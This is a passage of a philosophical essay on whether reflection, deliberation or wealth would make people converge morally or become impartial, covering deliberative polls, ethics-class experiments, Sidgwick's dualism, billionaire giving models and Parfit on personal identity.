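In "The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors" (2014), Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared the conduct of ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other departments, using a survey of more than 500 professors in five US states. Sixty percent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with only 19% of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, against 45% of the professors outside philosophy, a difference too small to rule out chance. The ethicists behaved no better than their colleagues on most other matters either.

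Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They too found that ethicists generally behaved no better, except that they reported eating less meat. So people who study ethics can come to believe something unusual without acting on it much. This is the gap between the first two of the four claims that people confuse.

### Do people agree more after talking?

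The political scientist James Fishkin invented the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it were better informed. A random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, spends a few days in moderated discussions and sessions with experts, then answers the questionnaire again.

In 2019, 523 American voters gathered near Dallas to deliberate in a poll called America in One Room. "Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?" (Fishkin et al., 2021) compared them with a control group that didn't deliberate. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the 26 proposals that had divided them most. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the country fell from about 80% to about 40%.

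Most of these polls have had less dramatic effects. Robert Luskin and colleagues (2022), in "Deliberative Distortions?", examined 2,601 combinations of a discussion group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls. They asked whether discussion moves people towards their "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones they would have with unlimited information and reflection, or whether social pressure distorts their views. They found no strong or routine tendency for group members to become more alike or for groups to become more extreme. That is reassuring about social pressure, but it gives little support to the idea that information and discussion produce agreement.

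People can agree about the structure of a dispute without agreeing on the answer. Suppose Ruth, Omar and their friend Mei must decide whether to give all, half or none of a galaxy to happiness machines:

- Ruth prefers all to half, and half to none.
- Omar, in a conciliatory mood, prefers half to none, and none to all.
- Mei prefers none to all, and all to half, because she thinks a divided galaxy would be the worst of both worlds.

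If they vote on two options at a time, all beats half, half beats none, and none beats all, so no option wins. Now suppose discussion persuades Mei that the only question is how many machines there should be, and that fewer is better. She then prefers none to half, and half to all. Half now beats both alternatives, although all three people have kept their original favourites. Their preferences have become "single-peaked", meaning the options can be put in a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction.

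In "Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy" (2013), Christian List and colleagues looked for this effect in data from deliberative polls. Preferences did move closer to being single-peaked, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. People didn't generally agree more on the answer, so this shift isn't convergence, though it could still be very useful to people who have to share a future.

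Without balanced materials and politically mixed groups, discussion can push people's views apart. In "What Happened on Deliberation Day?", David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) had about sixty people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups within each city. Most of the Boulder groups became more liberal and most of the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members of each group agreed more with each other afterwards, but the two cities were further apart. The world's regions seem to have moved apart in a similar way over forty years.

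An AI mediator may be able to bring a group with mixed views closer to agreement. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested one in "AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation". People in small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question, a language model drafted statements that the group might endorse, and the members criticised the draft they liked best, which the model then revised. The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together. The team got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample.

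But the researchers had trained the system to write statements that people would endorse, and people can endorse the same statement for different reasons. Ruth and Omar would both sign "future beings should have good lives", a sentence a skilful mediator might find within minutes, but they would still want different things.

### Can an argument change what people do?

In "Do ethics classes influence student behavior?" (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,143 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article and took part in a 50-minute discussion, and could also watch a video. Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity.

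The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among those who had studied meat ethics, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while it stayed at 52% among the others. In a follow-up by the same team, "Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics", agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the share of these larger purchases that contained meat fell from 51% to 42%.

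These are impressive results for an hour's discussion and some reading, especially since receipts are much better evidence than people's own reports of what they ate. But the students knew their teachers' topic, the receipts covered only campus purchases, and the researchers couldn't tell which part of the teaching mattered. Most attempts to change people's diets achieve less. In "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem", Seth Ariel Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur (2025) pooled 41 studies and found a tiny average effect of about 0.07 standard deviations.

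The classes also made the students disagree more. If 29% of a group accept a claim, two members picked at random will differ about it 41% of the time (2 × 0.29 × 0.71). If 43% accept it, they will differ 49% of the time. When most people start out rejecting a claim, a good argument for it increases disagreement until half of them accept it, unless it persuades everybody at once. If more discussion kept persuading students, they would eventually agree more again, but nobody has run the class for long enough to see.

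### How far do people move, and in which direction?

An hour-long class on the ethics of eating meat changed the opinions of perhaps one student in six, and fewer changed what they ate for lunch. A few days of well-organised deliberation can change many more minds on a particular policy, though it usually doesn't. When people in these studies change their views, the direction is often predictable from the arguments they were given or the people they were with. For example, the class made students more critical of eating meat, and liberals who spent an evening with other liberals became more liberal.

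In the random-walk model's terms, this looks more like a push than a pull. The clearest cases of convergence are among people who influence one another because they share a discussion group, a mediator or a part of the world. Ruth and Omar's views would therefore probably end up closer if they spent their thousand years reflecting together rather than alone, and somebody would have to decide who else took part.

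## Would reflection or wealth make people more impartial?

So far Ruth and Omar have disagreed about what is good. They could settle that and still fight over who gets it, because each might want most of it for themselves or their family. They would have fewer such fights if they were impartial, which means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. People might become impartial through reflection, or they might become so rich that they run out of things to want for themselves and spend the rest of their money on others.

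### The point of view of the universe

The classic argument that reason supports impartiality is in *Methods of Ethics*, by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick starts with a single life. A toothache next year will hurt as much as one today, so it makes no sense to care less about it merely because it comes later (though you can care less if it might never come). A person's good on the whole is made up of the good at every moment of her life. Sidgwick then reasons the same way about people. Universal good is made up of the good of every individual, and from "the point of view" of the universe nobody's good matters more than anybody else's. He also finds it evident that a rational being should aim at good generally, so he concludes that each of us ought to care about other people's good as much as our own.

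In practice this is less demanding than it sounds, because we usually know best how to help the people close to us. But an egoist can avoid the conclusion altogether by saying that his own happiness is the right thing *for him* to aim at, without claiming that it is part of some universal good. Sidgwick couldn't show that this was a mistake. He thought the distinction between one person and another was "real and fundamental", and he believed it was irrational to sacrifice his own happiness.

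Sidgwick was left with two principles that both seemed self-evident but conflict whenever doing good leaves the person who does it worse off. A God who rewarded virtue would remove the conflict, but he found no intuition that such a God exists. Without one, he thought, reason in these cases is "divided against itself", and the stronger non-rational impulse decides. This is his "dualism of practical reason". Skelton writes in *On Henry Sidgwick's "My Station and Its Duties"* that Sidgwick reportedly told a friend that the first word of his book was "Ethics" and the last was "failure".

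The dualism counts against the idea that reflection would make people impartial. Sidgwick reflected about as carefully as anyone has, and he ended up accepting both principles. If he was right, one person could give away a fortune and another could keep it, and neither would be reasoning badly.

Thomas Nagel (1986), in *The View from Nowhere*, tries to persuade the egoist by starting from pain. If you have a migraine and consider it while setting aside the fact that it is yours, it doesn't seem any less bad. Nagel thinks the natural reaction is "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it." If so, your pain gives everybody a reason to stop it, and other people's pain gives you one. An egoist may protest that he only wanted *his* headache to stop. Nagel answers that the thought of yourself plays no part in how bad your pain seems to you.

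This is fairly convincing for a migraine but much less so for other things people care about. If Omar wants to learn the cello, he has a reason to practise, but Ruth doesn't have much reason to pay for his lessons. Nagel (1980) accepts that many values stay tied to a particular person's projects.

### Singer's escalator

Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, suggests how people might become more impartial without intending to. Humans live in groups and have to defend their conduct to one another. "Because it's good for me" persuades nobody else, so they learn to give reasons that don't favour the speaker. At first these reasons take only the group's members into account. For example, Singer quotes a Greek epitaph from the fifth century BC, according to which a man killed seven enemies and brought sorrow to no one on earth.

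He compares reasoning to an escalator. You may get on intending to go only a few metres and then find it hard to get off before the end. Someone who has accepted that "because I'm me" doesn't justify anything may struggle to explain why "because we're us" is any better.

One of his examples is inheritance law. In many parts of Europe, the state used to take a foreigner's property when they died. Revolutionary France abolished this rule in 1790 because it was contrary to human brotherhood. A few years later the Code Napoléon limited the change to foreigners whose own countries treated French citizens the same way, and in 1819 France dropped that limit too. The example fits the escalator, but it would also fit if governments wanted foreigners to trade and invest.

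Singer expects rational, social beings in a remote galaxy to drift towards impartiality too, though he allows that the forces holding them back might be stronger than ours. Such a drift would make broad convergence, which includes aliens and AIs, more likely. But he also says that the impartial principle is only a framework, which is empty until there are beings with interests to put into it. Even if Ruth and Omar were both perfectly impartial, they would still disagree about the happiness machines.

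### Does evolution count against egoism?

In *The Point of View of the Universe*, a book that takes its title from Sidgwick, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer try to settle his dualism. (By then Singer had changed his mind about moral truth. In 1981 he found the idea of objective values mysterious, and in the later book he defends objective reasons that don't depend on anyone's desires.) Their argument is roughly:

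1. Evolution would have given us the belief that our own interests matter most, whether or not that belief was true.
2. Evolution wouldn't have given us the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as our own, since acting on it usually leaves a person with fewer descendants.
3. So the second belief probably comes from our general ability to reason, and deserves more trust.

The philosopher Roger Crisp objects to step 1, arguing that evolution should produce people who care about their relatives as well as themselves. This echoes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's remark that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Pure egoism is as far from this mix of concerns as pure benevolence is. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) concede that evolution wouldn't select for egoism exactly, but reply that looking after yourself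 normally helps you to reproduce and sacrificing yourself for strangers normally doesn't. This seems right, and may be enough to cast some doubt on the extra weight people give to themselves. Singer and de Lazari-Radek call their own argument "persuasive but not decisive".

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, thinks that if evolutionary origins discredit partiality, they should also discredit our belief that pain is bad, and perhaps everything else we believe about well-being. The belief about pain has as obvious an evolutionary explanation as any, since animals that enjoyed injury would leave few descendants. We could then be sure that everyone's good matters equally but have no idea what anyone's good is. If we can defend the belief about pain despite its origins, Kahane thinks we can defend partial beliefs too.

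A defender might borrow Nagel's point and answer that we know pain is bad by feeling it, but we don't learn by feeling it that our own pain matters more than a stranger's. This looks like the most promising reply, but the argument would then rest mainly on experience, with evolution playing a minor part.

Crisp has since moved some way towards his opponents. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2025), he still thinks egoism resists the evolutionary argument as well as benevolence does. But he imagines visiting two planets. On one, rational beings throw away something valuable for no reason. On the other, they give no weight to whether a benefit goes to themselves or to somebody else. He finds it much easier to call the first planet's inhabitants irrational. He also thinks that egoism depends on a doubtful common-sense view of personal identity.

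Crisp defended something like Sidgwick's dualism in 2006 and grew more impartial as he thought about it, but he doesn't expect everyone to do the same. He suspects that the vast majority of rational people would think it self-evident that we owe our own children more than we owe strangers. He also thinks that convergence among moral philosophers looks as distant now as it did a century ago, and that philosophers who disagree with their equals should suspend judgement.

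### How much more may you count yourself?

Sidgwick treated the choice between self-interest and the impartial good as all or nothing. Parfit and Crisp have pointed out that both could give us reasons that carry some weight. In one of Parfit's examples, you are in a shipwreck and can save either your own life or the life of a stranger who would live longer. Parfit thinks you have sufficient reason to save yourself, even if that makes the outcome slightly worse. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that the stranger has an even stronger reason to hope you will save *her*, and that your reason seems stronger only from your own point of view.

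Suppose Ruth would live another 30 years and the stranger another 36, and that Ruth counts her own good *m* times as much as a stranger's. She will save herself if *m* is above 36/30, or 1.2. For Sidgwick's benevolent person *m* is 1, and for an egoist it is unlimited. Ruth can't work out what *m* should be from facts about the shipwreck, so unless there is a moral truth about *m*, it is another free parameter.

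The exact value of *m* may not matter for very large decisions. If *m* is 1,000, Ruth would still put 1,001 strangers ahead of herself when each had as much at stake as she did. A decision about a galaxy could affect trillions. People who are quite selfish by Sidgwick's standard could therefore agree on what to do with the galaxy, as long as what they wanted for themselves stayed small.

### Love and loyalty

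Much of people's partiality comes from their attachments and projects rather than from selfishness. Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. Williams thought that if the man first works out that saving one's wife is permissible in such situations, he has "one thought too many". He also thought that our deepest projects and attachments give us our reasons to go on living, so it would be unreasonable to ask us to drop them whenever that would be better from an impartial point of view.

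Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, makes a related criticism of Sidgwick. He argues that a person who takes up that point of view has to separate what justifies her life from the dispositions that make her who she is. As a theorist, Ruth would value her loyalty to her friends because loyalty tends to promote the general good, but someone who thought of her friends that way wouldn't be very loyal.

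Idealised reflection could also strengthen these attachments. On Lewis's test, we value what we desire to desire, and most parents would be horrified to stop loving their own children more than strangers' children. If Omar pictured every child as vividly as his own son, he would probably care much more about the others. But he might decide that all children were equally lovable and still think that being this boy's father gave him a reason to put him first. Korsgaard, replying to Nagel, holds that values arise from the relations between people rather than belonging simply to one person or to the universe. Her view leaves room for such a reason.

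Forethought imagines someone who, after reflection, can no longer justify spending more on a partner's birthday than on a stranger. That might happen, but it isn't clear that someone who reaches this view has reflected better than someone who doesn't.

### When everyone agrees to favour their own

Suppose reflection does lead everyone to endorse partiality, so Ruth and Omar both accept the principle "favour your own children". If Ruth's daughter and Omar's son catch the same disease and there is only one dose of medicine, each parent will want it for their own child.

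Ruth and Omar agree completely about ethics. Each acts on the principle, and each thinks the other is right to do so. Ruth would even think less of Omar if he let her have the dose without a struggle. But she wants the dose for her daughter and he wants it for his son, so the same principle leads them to want incompatible outcomes.

Philosophers call a reason "agent-relative" if it refers back to the person who has it ("help *your* children") and "agent-neutral" if it doesn't ("help children"). The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Reasons for Action* traces one version of the distinction to Nagel's 1970 book, which used the terms "subjective" and "objective". Two people who share all their agent-neutral values want the same outcomes. If Ruth and Omar had accepted only "help children", they would both have wanted the dose to go to whichever child needed it more, and they could have asked a doctor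 which child that was.

Egoism also has an agent-relative form, which Singer calls disinterested egoism, the view that everyone ought to pursue their own interests. He grants that this view is consistent and favours no one in particular, but he doubts that any group would adopt it, because it might be disastrous for all of them. For example, suppose Ruth can give her own daughter one year of music lessons or Omar's son two, because she teaches his instrument, and Omar can likewise give his own son one year or Ruth's daughter two. If both parents favour their own child, each child gets one year instead of the two they would get if both favoured the other's. Sensible partial parents would agree to swap, but each would still be bargaining for the best outcome for their own child.

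So people could converge completely on agent-relative principles without improving the future much, even if partiality is morally correct and the convergence is therefore accurate. Forethought's WAM-convergence requires people to promote what makes the future good, and few people would be doing that if the galaxy were divided among families who each wanted all of it.

A second dose would have ended Ruth and Omar's conflict. Many partial wants can likewise be satisfied with a limited amount of resources. A parent who wants a healthy child, for example, doesn't want ten thousand times more health for her each year. People rich enough to satisfy such wants might have a great deal left over.

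### What do people buy when they have everything?

Forethought expects that after advanced AI has automated the economy, the people who decide how society goes will be millions or even billions of times richer than people are now. Most people have both selfish and altruistic wants. Selfish wants usually fade quickly as they are met, because a second house adds less to your life than the first. Altruistic wants may fade slowly or not at all, since saving the thousandth child does as much good as saving the first. So as people get richer, more of each extra dollar should go to altruism.

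The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose Omar has wealth *W*, spends *c* on himself and gives the rest away, and that his satisfaction is

log(*c*) + *a*(*W* − *c*), with *a* = 0.000001 per dollar.

An extra dollar is worth 1/*c* to him if he spends it on himself and *a* if he gives it away. When he is spending $50,000 on himself, spending another dollar on himself is worth twenty times as much to him as giving it away, so his altruism is weak. But 1/*c* falls as he spends more, and it equals *a* when *c* reaches $1 million, so he never spends more than that on himself. With half a million dollars he gives nothing, with $2 million he gives half, and with $1 billion he gives 99.9%.

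Even if he were less generous, with *a* ten times smaller, he would keep only $10 million and give away the other 99% of his billion.

The result depends on all of Omar's selfish wants fading, and Forethought points out that they might not. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss is exactly twice as good as 1,000, or want ever more copies of himself to enjoy it. He might want more shrines in his honour, or want to collect galaxies. Some people want to have more than a rival has, and two such rivals can spend any amount of money trying to outdo each other.

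So give Omar a want of this kind. Each dollar he spends on his collection is worth *b* = 0.0000011 to him, which is 10% more than a dollar given away. If *d* is what he gives and *g* is what he spends on collecting, his satisfaction is now

log(*c*) + *ad* + *bg*, where *c* + *d* + *g* = *W*.

He spends about $909,000 on his own ordinary consumption, the point at which 1/*c* equals *b*, and the other $999 million on the collection. His giving falls to zero, even though he is exactly as altruistic as before. If *b* had been 10% lower than *a* instead, he would have collected nothing and given away 99.9% of his money.

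A preference is linear if each further dollar spent on it is worth as much as the last. At very high levels of wealth, people's strongest linear preference determines how they use nearly all their money. Forethought accepts that linear preferences will probably determine how most resources are used if people decide this deliberately. But these preferences may be selfish or come from a mistaken ideology.

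Giving could also matter less to people the more they have already given. Suppose Omar's satisfaction is log(*c*) + *k* log(*d*), where *c* is what he spends on himself and *d* is what he gives away. He then gives away the fraction *k*/(1 + *k*) of whatever he has. If *k* is 0.064, he gives away 6%, whether he has a thousand dollars or a trillion.

### What billionaires do

Billionaires are the nearest thing we have to a test of whether wealth makes people more impartial. In August 2025, Forethought roughly estimated the total wealth of the world's billionaires at $16 trillion. If they earn a 5% real return, they could spend $800 billion a year without getting any poorer. They give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, which is about 6% of that return and 0.3% of their wealth. More generally, Forethought finds very little correlation between how rich people are and what proportion they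 give, and says the correlation might even be negative within rich countries.

This is far from 99.9%. It fits both the version of Omar whose altruism fades and the version who collects things.

Billionaires' current giving is limited evidence of how much people would give if they were richer. Some billionaires intend to give most of their money away later, and many hold it as shares in companies they want to control. Those who gave early and generously may no longer be billionaires, so the figures may leave out some of the most generous people. Future people could also be far richer than today's billionaires, for example if they owned a galaxy. Forethought says only that the figures "weakly" suggest that more wealth won't greatly raise the share people give, and it still expects that share to be somewhat larger in future. It also expects technology to offer new ways of spending money on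 oneself, which would reduce the share given.

A reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary suggested that prosperity might indirectly make people more impartial. People who grow up without hunger or abuse may have more time and emotional capacity to think about ethics, and richer people do seem to care more about political issues beyond their own material needs. Moorhouse partly agreed, but replied that even the very rich have other uses for their time than thinking about ethics, and still compete with one another for status. He added that when helping people becomes cheaper, it usually becomes cheaper for them to help themselves too. If so, Omar may have fewer obvious ways to be generous in a richer world, except towards animals and others who can't buy what they need.

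### Do patient people inherit the future?

Even if wealth doesn't make anyone more altruistic, altruists might end up with more of the wealth. Most people would rather have something now than later, so they spend money they could have invested. An impartial person has less reason to spend now, because a stranger in 200 years matters as much to her as a stranger today, and her savings could help many more people by then. She might also have more children for similar reasons, and pass her values on to some of them.

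Small differences in saving have large effects if they last. Suppose patient altruists own 1% of the world's wealth and reinvest all of their 5% return, while everyone else spends part of theirs and grows only 3% richer each year. Even if the altruists persuade nobody, they will own half of the world's wealth after about 240 years and more than 99% after 500.

However, this process selects for saving. Sidgwick distinguished concern for one's own future from concern for other people, and a perfectly prudent egoist who expected to live for a thousand years would save as much as a patient altruist. So would the trustees of a fund for building shrines, or a sect waiting to impose its beliefs on everyone else. The process selects against an altruist who gives her money to people who are hungry today. Forethought adds that someone can be moral, extremely patient and completely misguided, and that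 it might even be right to care less about the future, in which case patient people would be mistaken.

The process may also be too slow. If people make the most important decisions about the future within the next century and those decisions last, the altruists in this example will own about 6% of the world's wealth at the time of those decisions.

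## Would people stop caring about personal identity?

An egoist who saves for a thousand years assumes that he will be the one who spends the money. Crisp doubts egoism partly because it relies on this assumption, and the best-known argument against the assumption is Parfit's. In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) says that most of us have strong but false beliefs about what our continued existence involves, and that giving them up might affect some of our emotions and moral principles. If reflection led people to give up these beliefs, they might care less about which experiences are theirs and more about everyone's, though this might not happen even if Parfit is right about identity.

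### Travelling to Mars by radio

Suppose Ruth wants to visit Mars. She steps into a cubicle on Earth and presses a button. A machine records the exact state of all her cells and destroys her body. It sends the information by radio to Mars, where another machine builds a perfect copy out of new matter. The woman who wakes up there seems to remember pressing the button and is just like Ruth in every other way. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls this "teletransportation". Some people think it is just a very fast way to travel. Others think Ruth has died and a replica has taken her place.

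They agree about what the woman on Mars is like. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit gives the example of two white billiard balls, which can be exactly alike and still be two balls. If you paint one red, it is no longer like it was, but it is still the same ball. The dispute about Ruth is over this second kind of sameness, which philosophers call numerical identity. It seems to matter enormously, because we assume that if the woman on Mars will be in pain tomorrow, either Ruth will feel that pain or she won't.

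Parfit thinks the question of whether a future person would be you would always have a yes-or-no answer only if each of us were something like a soul, an indivisible thing that exists separately from our brain, body and experiences. He thinks we might have found good evidence for souls, such as proof of reincarnation, but we haven't. So he accepts reductionism, the view that a person's continued existence consists only in physical and psychological continuity.

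Most of us are already reductionists about clubs. In Chappell's example, a club lapses, and years later one of its members starts it again with new friends. We can know everything that happened and still not know whether to call it the same club. To show that the same is true of people, Parfit imagines a range of operations in which surgeons replace anywhere from none to all of a person's cells with exact duplicates. Replacing all of them amounts to teletransportation.

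If Ruth doesn't survive the replacement of all her cells, there must be some point in the range where a few more cells make the difference between life and death. This is hard to believe, and nobody could find the point, because the woman who wakes up will always think she is Ruth. Someone who thinks Ruth survives even total replacement can consider a second range, in which the new cells are less and less like hers, until the last operation produces a replica of Greta Garbo. Parfit concludes that in the middle of such a range, "Will that be Ruth?" is an empty question. We could know exactly what will happen without having an answer, since "yes" and "no" would be two descriptions of the same outcome.

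### One person becomes two

Parfit argues that identity is not what we should care about, even in ordinary cases where it is clear who is who. He imagines that a person divides. Suppose that either half of Omar's brain could support his whole mental life, and that surgeons transplant each half into a new body. Two men wake up, Lefty and Righty, and each seems to remember Omar's life and has his character and plans.

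Omar can't be both men, because they are two different people. (If Lefty killed Righty, it would be murder and not suicide.) He can hardly be just one of them either, since nothing favours Lefty over Righty. So the best description is that he is neither. The argument then runs:

1. If only Lefty had woken up, Omar would have survived, and his relation to Lefty would have contained everything that matters in survival.
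2. Whether Righty also wakes up makes no difference to Omar's relation to Lefty.
3. So Omar's relation to Lefty still contains everything that matters when both men wake up.
4. But when both men wake up, Omar isn't Lefty.
5. So identity isn't what matters in survival.

It would be strange for Omar to regard the operation as like dying. As Parfit puts it, "Two does not equal zero."

He thinks that what matters instead is Relation R, which is psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. Two stages of a life are connected to the extent that there are direct links between them, such as memories, lasting traits, and intentions formed at one stage and carried out at the other. Suikkanen explains in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories* that connectedness is strong if there are at least half as many direct links as hold from one day to the next in nearly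 every actual life. Two stages are continuous if a chain of strong connections joins them. A woman of seventy who remembers almost nothing about being seven, and shares none of that child's aims, is barely connected to the child. But she is still continuous with her, because each day of her life in between was strongly connected to the next.

Parfit thinks that any cause of these links will do. If artificial eyes gave a blind person normal sight, it would be odd to reject them just because eyes don't normally work that way. So he thinks Ruth's relation to her replica also contains what matters. But he also concludes that, judged by what most of us believe about survival, ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and having a replica.

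### Should Ruth worry about tomorrow?

Suppose Ruth accepts all of this and will have a painful operation tomorrow. She presumably has the same reason to mind the pain as she would if it were a stranger's. Parfit's Extreme Claim is that she has no *special* reason to care about her own future beyond that, while his Moderate Claim is that Relation R gives her one.

The argument for the Extreme Claim is that Ruth has lost her reason to dread the operation. She used to think she should dread it because the woman in pain would be her, in some deep sense that went beyond memory and character, but she now thinks there is no such sense. Sidgwick asked why, if the self is only a series of feelings, one part of the series should care more about another part than about any other series. The reductionist John Perry concluded that Ruth has only as much reason to prevent her future pain as she has to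 prevent a stranger's, unless hers would interfere with her present projects.

A defender of the Moderate Claim might point out that we care specially about our children without being identical to them. But Parfit thinks this doesn't help, since someone who holds the Extreme Claim will ask why we should care specially about our children's futures either. Also, even if Ruth is more upset about her child's pain than about her own, she doesn't *anticipate* feeling it. Perhaps only the deep fact that Parfit rejects could justify anticipation.

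Chappell suggests that the deep fact may not make sense. If it doesn't, it seems unreasonable to demand it before we allow Ruth to anticipate tomorrow's pain. He admits that someone could conclude instead that anticipation never made sense. But if a new person replaces each of us at every moment, shooting somebody only stops the next person from coming into existence, and he takes the oddness of this as a reason to resist that conclusion.

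Parfit thought both claims were defensible and knew of no argument that refuted either. If he was right, two people could reflect perfectly well, both become reductionists, and still disagree about whether to be especially concerned about their own futures, so self-concern would be another question that reflection doesn't settle.

### Three places the concern could go

Parfit reports that before he changed his mind about personal identity, his life seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. Afterwards, the walls disappeared. He cared less about the rest of his own life and his death, and more about other people. He says he is only reporting how the view affected him, and that it may affect others differently.

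He also argues for greater impartiality. If facts about who has an experience are less deep, it becomes more plausible to care more about how good experiences are and less about who has them. Suikkanen explains that it also becomes more plausible to add up benefits across people, as we do within a single life. But in *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit says his view of identity only supports such moral claims and doesn't entail them.

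The gap is easy to see. If Ruth finds out that she has no special reason to help herself, she has lost a reason, and she hasn't gained one to help anybody else. She might respond in any of these ways:

- She extends the concern she had for herself to everyone.
- She loses it, so that she cares about her own future only as much as she cares about a stranger's.
- She moves it to Relation R, so that she cares most about whoever is most closely related to her in that way.

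Suppose a machine copies Ruth tonight without harming her. She now gives a weight of 1 to sparing herself a day of pain tomorrow and, because she is prudent, the same weight to sparing herself that pain in forty years. She gives a weight of 0.01 to sparing a stranger the same pain, and she thinks of the copy as a stranger.

If Ruth moves her concern to Relation R, she must decide how much less to care about herself in forty years, when she will be less connected to who she is now. *Subjective Prudential Value* (Dufner 2011) uses 20% to illustrate this kind of discount. The copy, however, will be about as connected to the present Ruth tomorrow as Ruth herself will be.

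| | Ruth tomorrow | Ruth in forty years | The copy | A stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before she reflects | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| She extends self-concern | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She loses self-concern | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| She moves it to Relation R | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.01 |

Now suppose Ruth can prevent a day of pain either for herself in forty years or for each of some number of strangers. Before she reflected, she would have helped the strangers only if there were more than a hundred of them. If she extends her self-concern, she would help them even if there were only two. If she moves it to Relation R, she would help them only if there were more than eighty, so she is hardly more impartial than before. Even with a discount of 90%, she would count her older self ten times as much as a stranger. She would also now put her copy ahead of ninety-nine strangers.

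If Ruth loses her self-concern, she gives everyone equal weight and is in that sense perfectly impartial, but she cares about everybody as little as she used to care about strangers. Suppose she wants an old bridge restored for its own sake, and gives this a weight of 0.05. She already preferred restoring the bridge to sparing a stranger a day of pain, and now she prefers it to sparing herself one. A complete egoist who lost his self-concern would care about nobody. So giving up identity leads to impartial care only if Ruth extends the concern she had for herself to everyone.

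Something else would have to make her do that. Nagel's view that pain seems bad whoever has it might be enough, but it would also be enough for someone who believed in souls, so reductionism would only have removed an obstacle. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, doubts that Ruth's concern about experiences would last if she stopped being interested in people's lives. He thinks we care how good experiences are mostly because we care about the people who have them, except for the experiences we are having right now. If he is right, Ruth is more likely to lose her self-concern than to extend it.

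Dufner describes how the concern could spread to some people but not everyone. In her example, we could cheat a much-loved brother out of some household items that we would inherit in a few decades. Even for a selfish person, this seems less rational than cheating a stranger for some immediate gain, because our distant self is only loosely connected to us, while the brother has shaped what we want and shares much of our life. If concern follows psychological ties like these, it will reach friends and family first and may never reach strangers on another continent.

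Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, accepts Parfit's view of what it is rational to care about in one's own future but denies that moral theories should follow it, so he also stops short of impartiality. On this view, Ruth could stop caring about identity when she thinks about her own future and still object to making one person suffer so that others benefit.

### Did anyone's concern depend on a deep self?

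All three responses assume that Ruth's self-concern was based on a mistake about identity, which several of Parfit's critics deny. The philosopher Susan Wolf, whom Adams quotes, says that Parfit convinced her of reductionism but that her interest in persons didn't diminish "a bit". Adams doubts that anybody outside philosophy uses a theory of identity to decide how much to care about their future. People simply care about themselves and those they love, and Parfit agrees that love needn't be based on reasons.

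Wolf also argues that we would behave strangely if we cared about people in proportion to their connectedness. A small child is only weakly connected to the adult she will become, so a parent would love that adult much less and have little reason to make the child less happy now for the adult's sake. Wolf adds that we care about people because they can live interesting and admirable lives, which an hour-long stage of a person can't do.

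This matters for Ruth and Omar because, if reductionism leads people to care about experiences rather than lives, Omar may start to see the appeal of a galaxy of happiness machines. But if Wolf is right, Omar could become a reductionist and still object that nobody in that galaxy has much of a life.

Parfit replied that the benefits of having a desire give us a reason to keep it, but can't show that the desire itself is rational. Indifference to what happens to us on future Tuesdays, for example, would be irrational even if it benefited us.

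Adams tries to answer this reply by describing what caring about identity makes possible. He regards his whole life as a project, so he can marry, take out a thirty-year mortgage, or start a scholarly book that will take twenty years, without caring less about his future whenever he expects to change. We couldn't make much sense of promises, careers or responsibility if we didn't treat our pasts and futures as our own. Adams thinks this creates a presumption that we aren't irrational to do so. But he accepts that it might also be rational to live in a radically different way, if we could. So on his view Ruth can rationally go on caring about identity after she has reflected, but he doesn't show that everyone would.

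Korsgaard (1989) argues in "Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency" that we unify ourselves by acting. Ruth has one body, so she can't do anything until she settles the conflicts among her motives. (Dufner notes that Korsgaard compares a person in this position to an ancient city whose citizens disagree and have to make laws.) Nearly everything Ruth does also takes time, so she has to think of herself as the one who will finish what she starts. On this view, she needs no theory about souls to regard her future as hers.

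Korsgaard's account of planning explains why Ruth should care about the parts of her future that her plans involve. It does less to explain why she should care about a pain in forty years that will interfere with nothing and that she will immediately forget. Perry could agree with everything Korsgaard says about planning and still think that Ruth has no special reason to mind that pain. People also carry out plans together, so if plans are what unify a person, it isn't obvious why that unity should be limited to Ruth.

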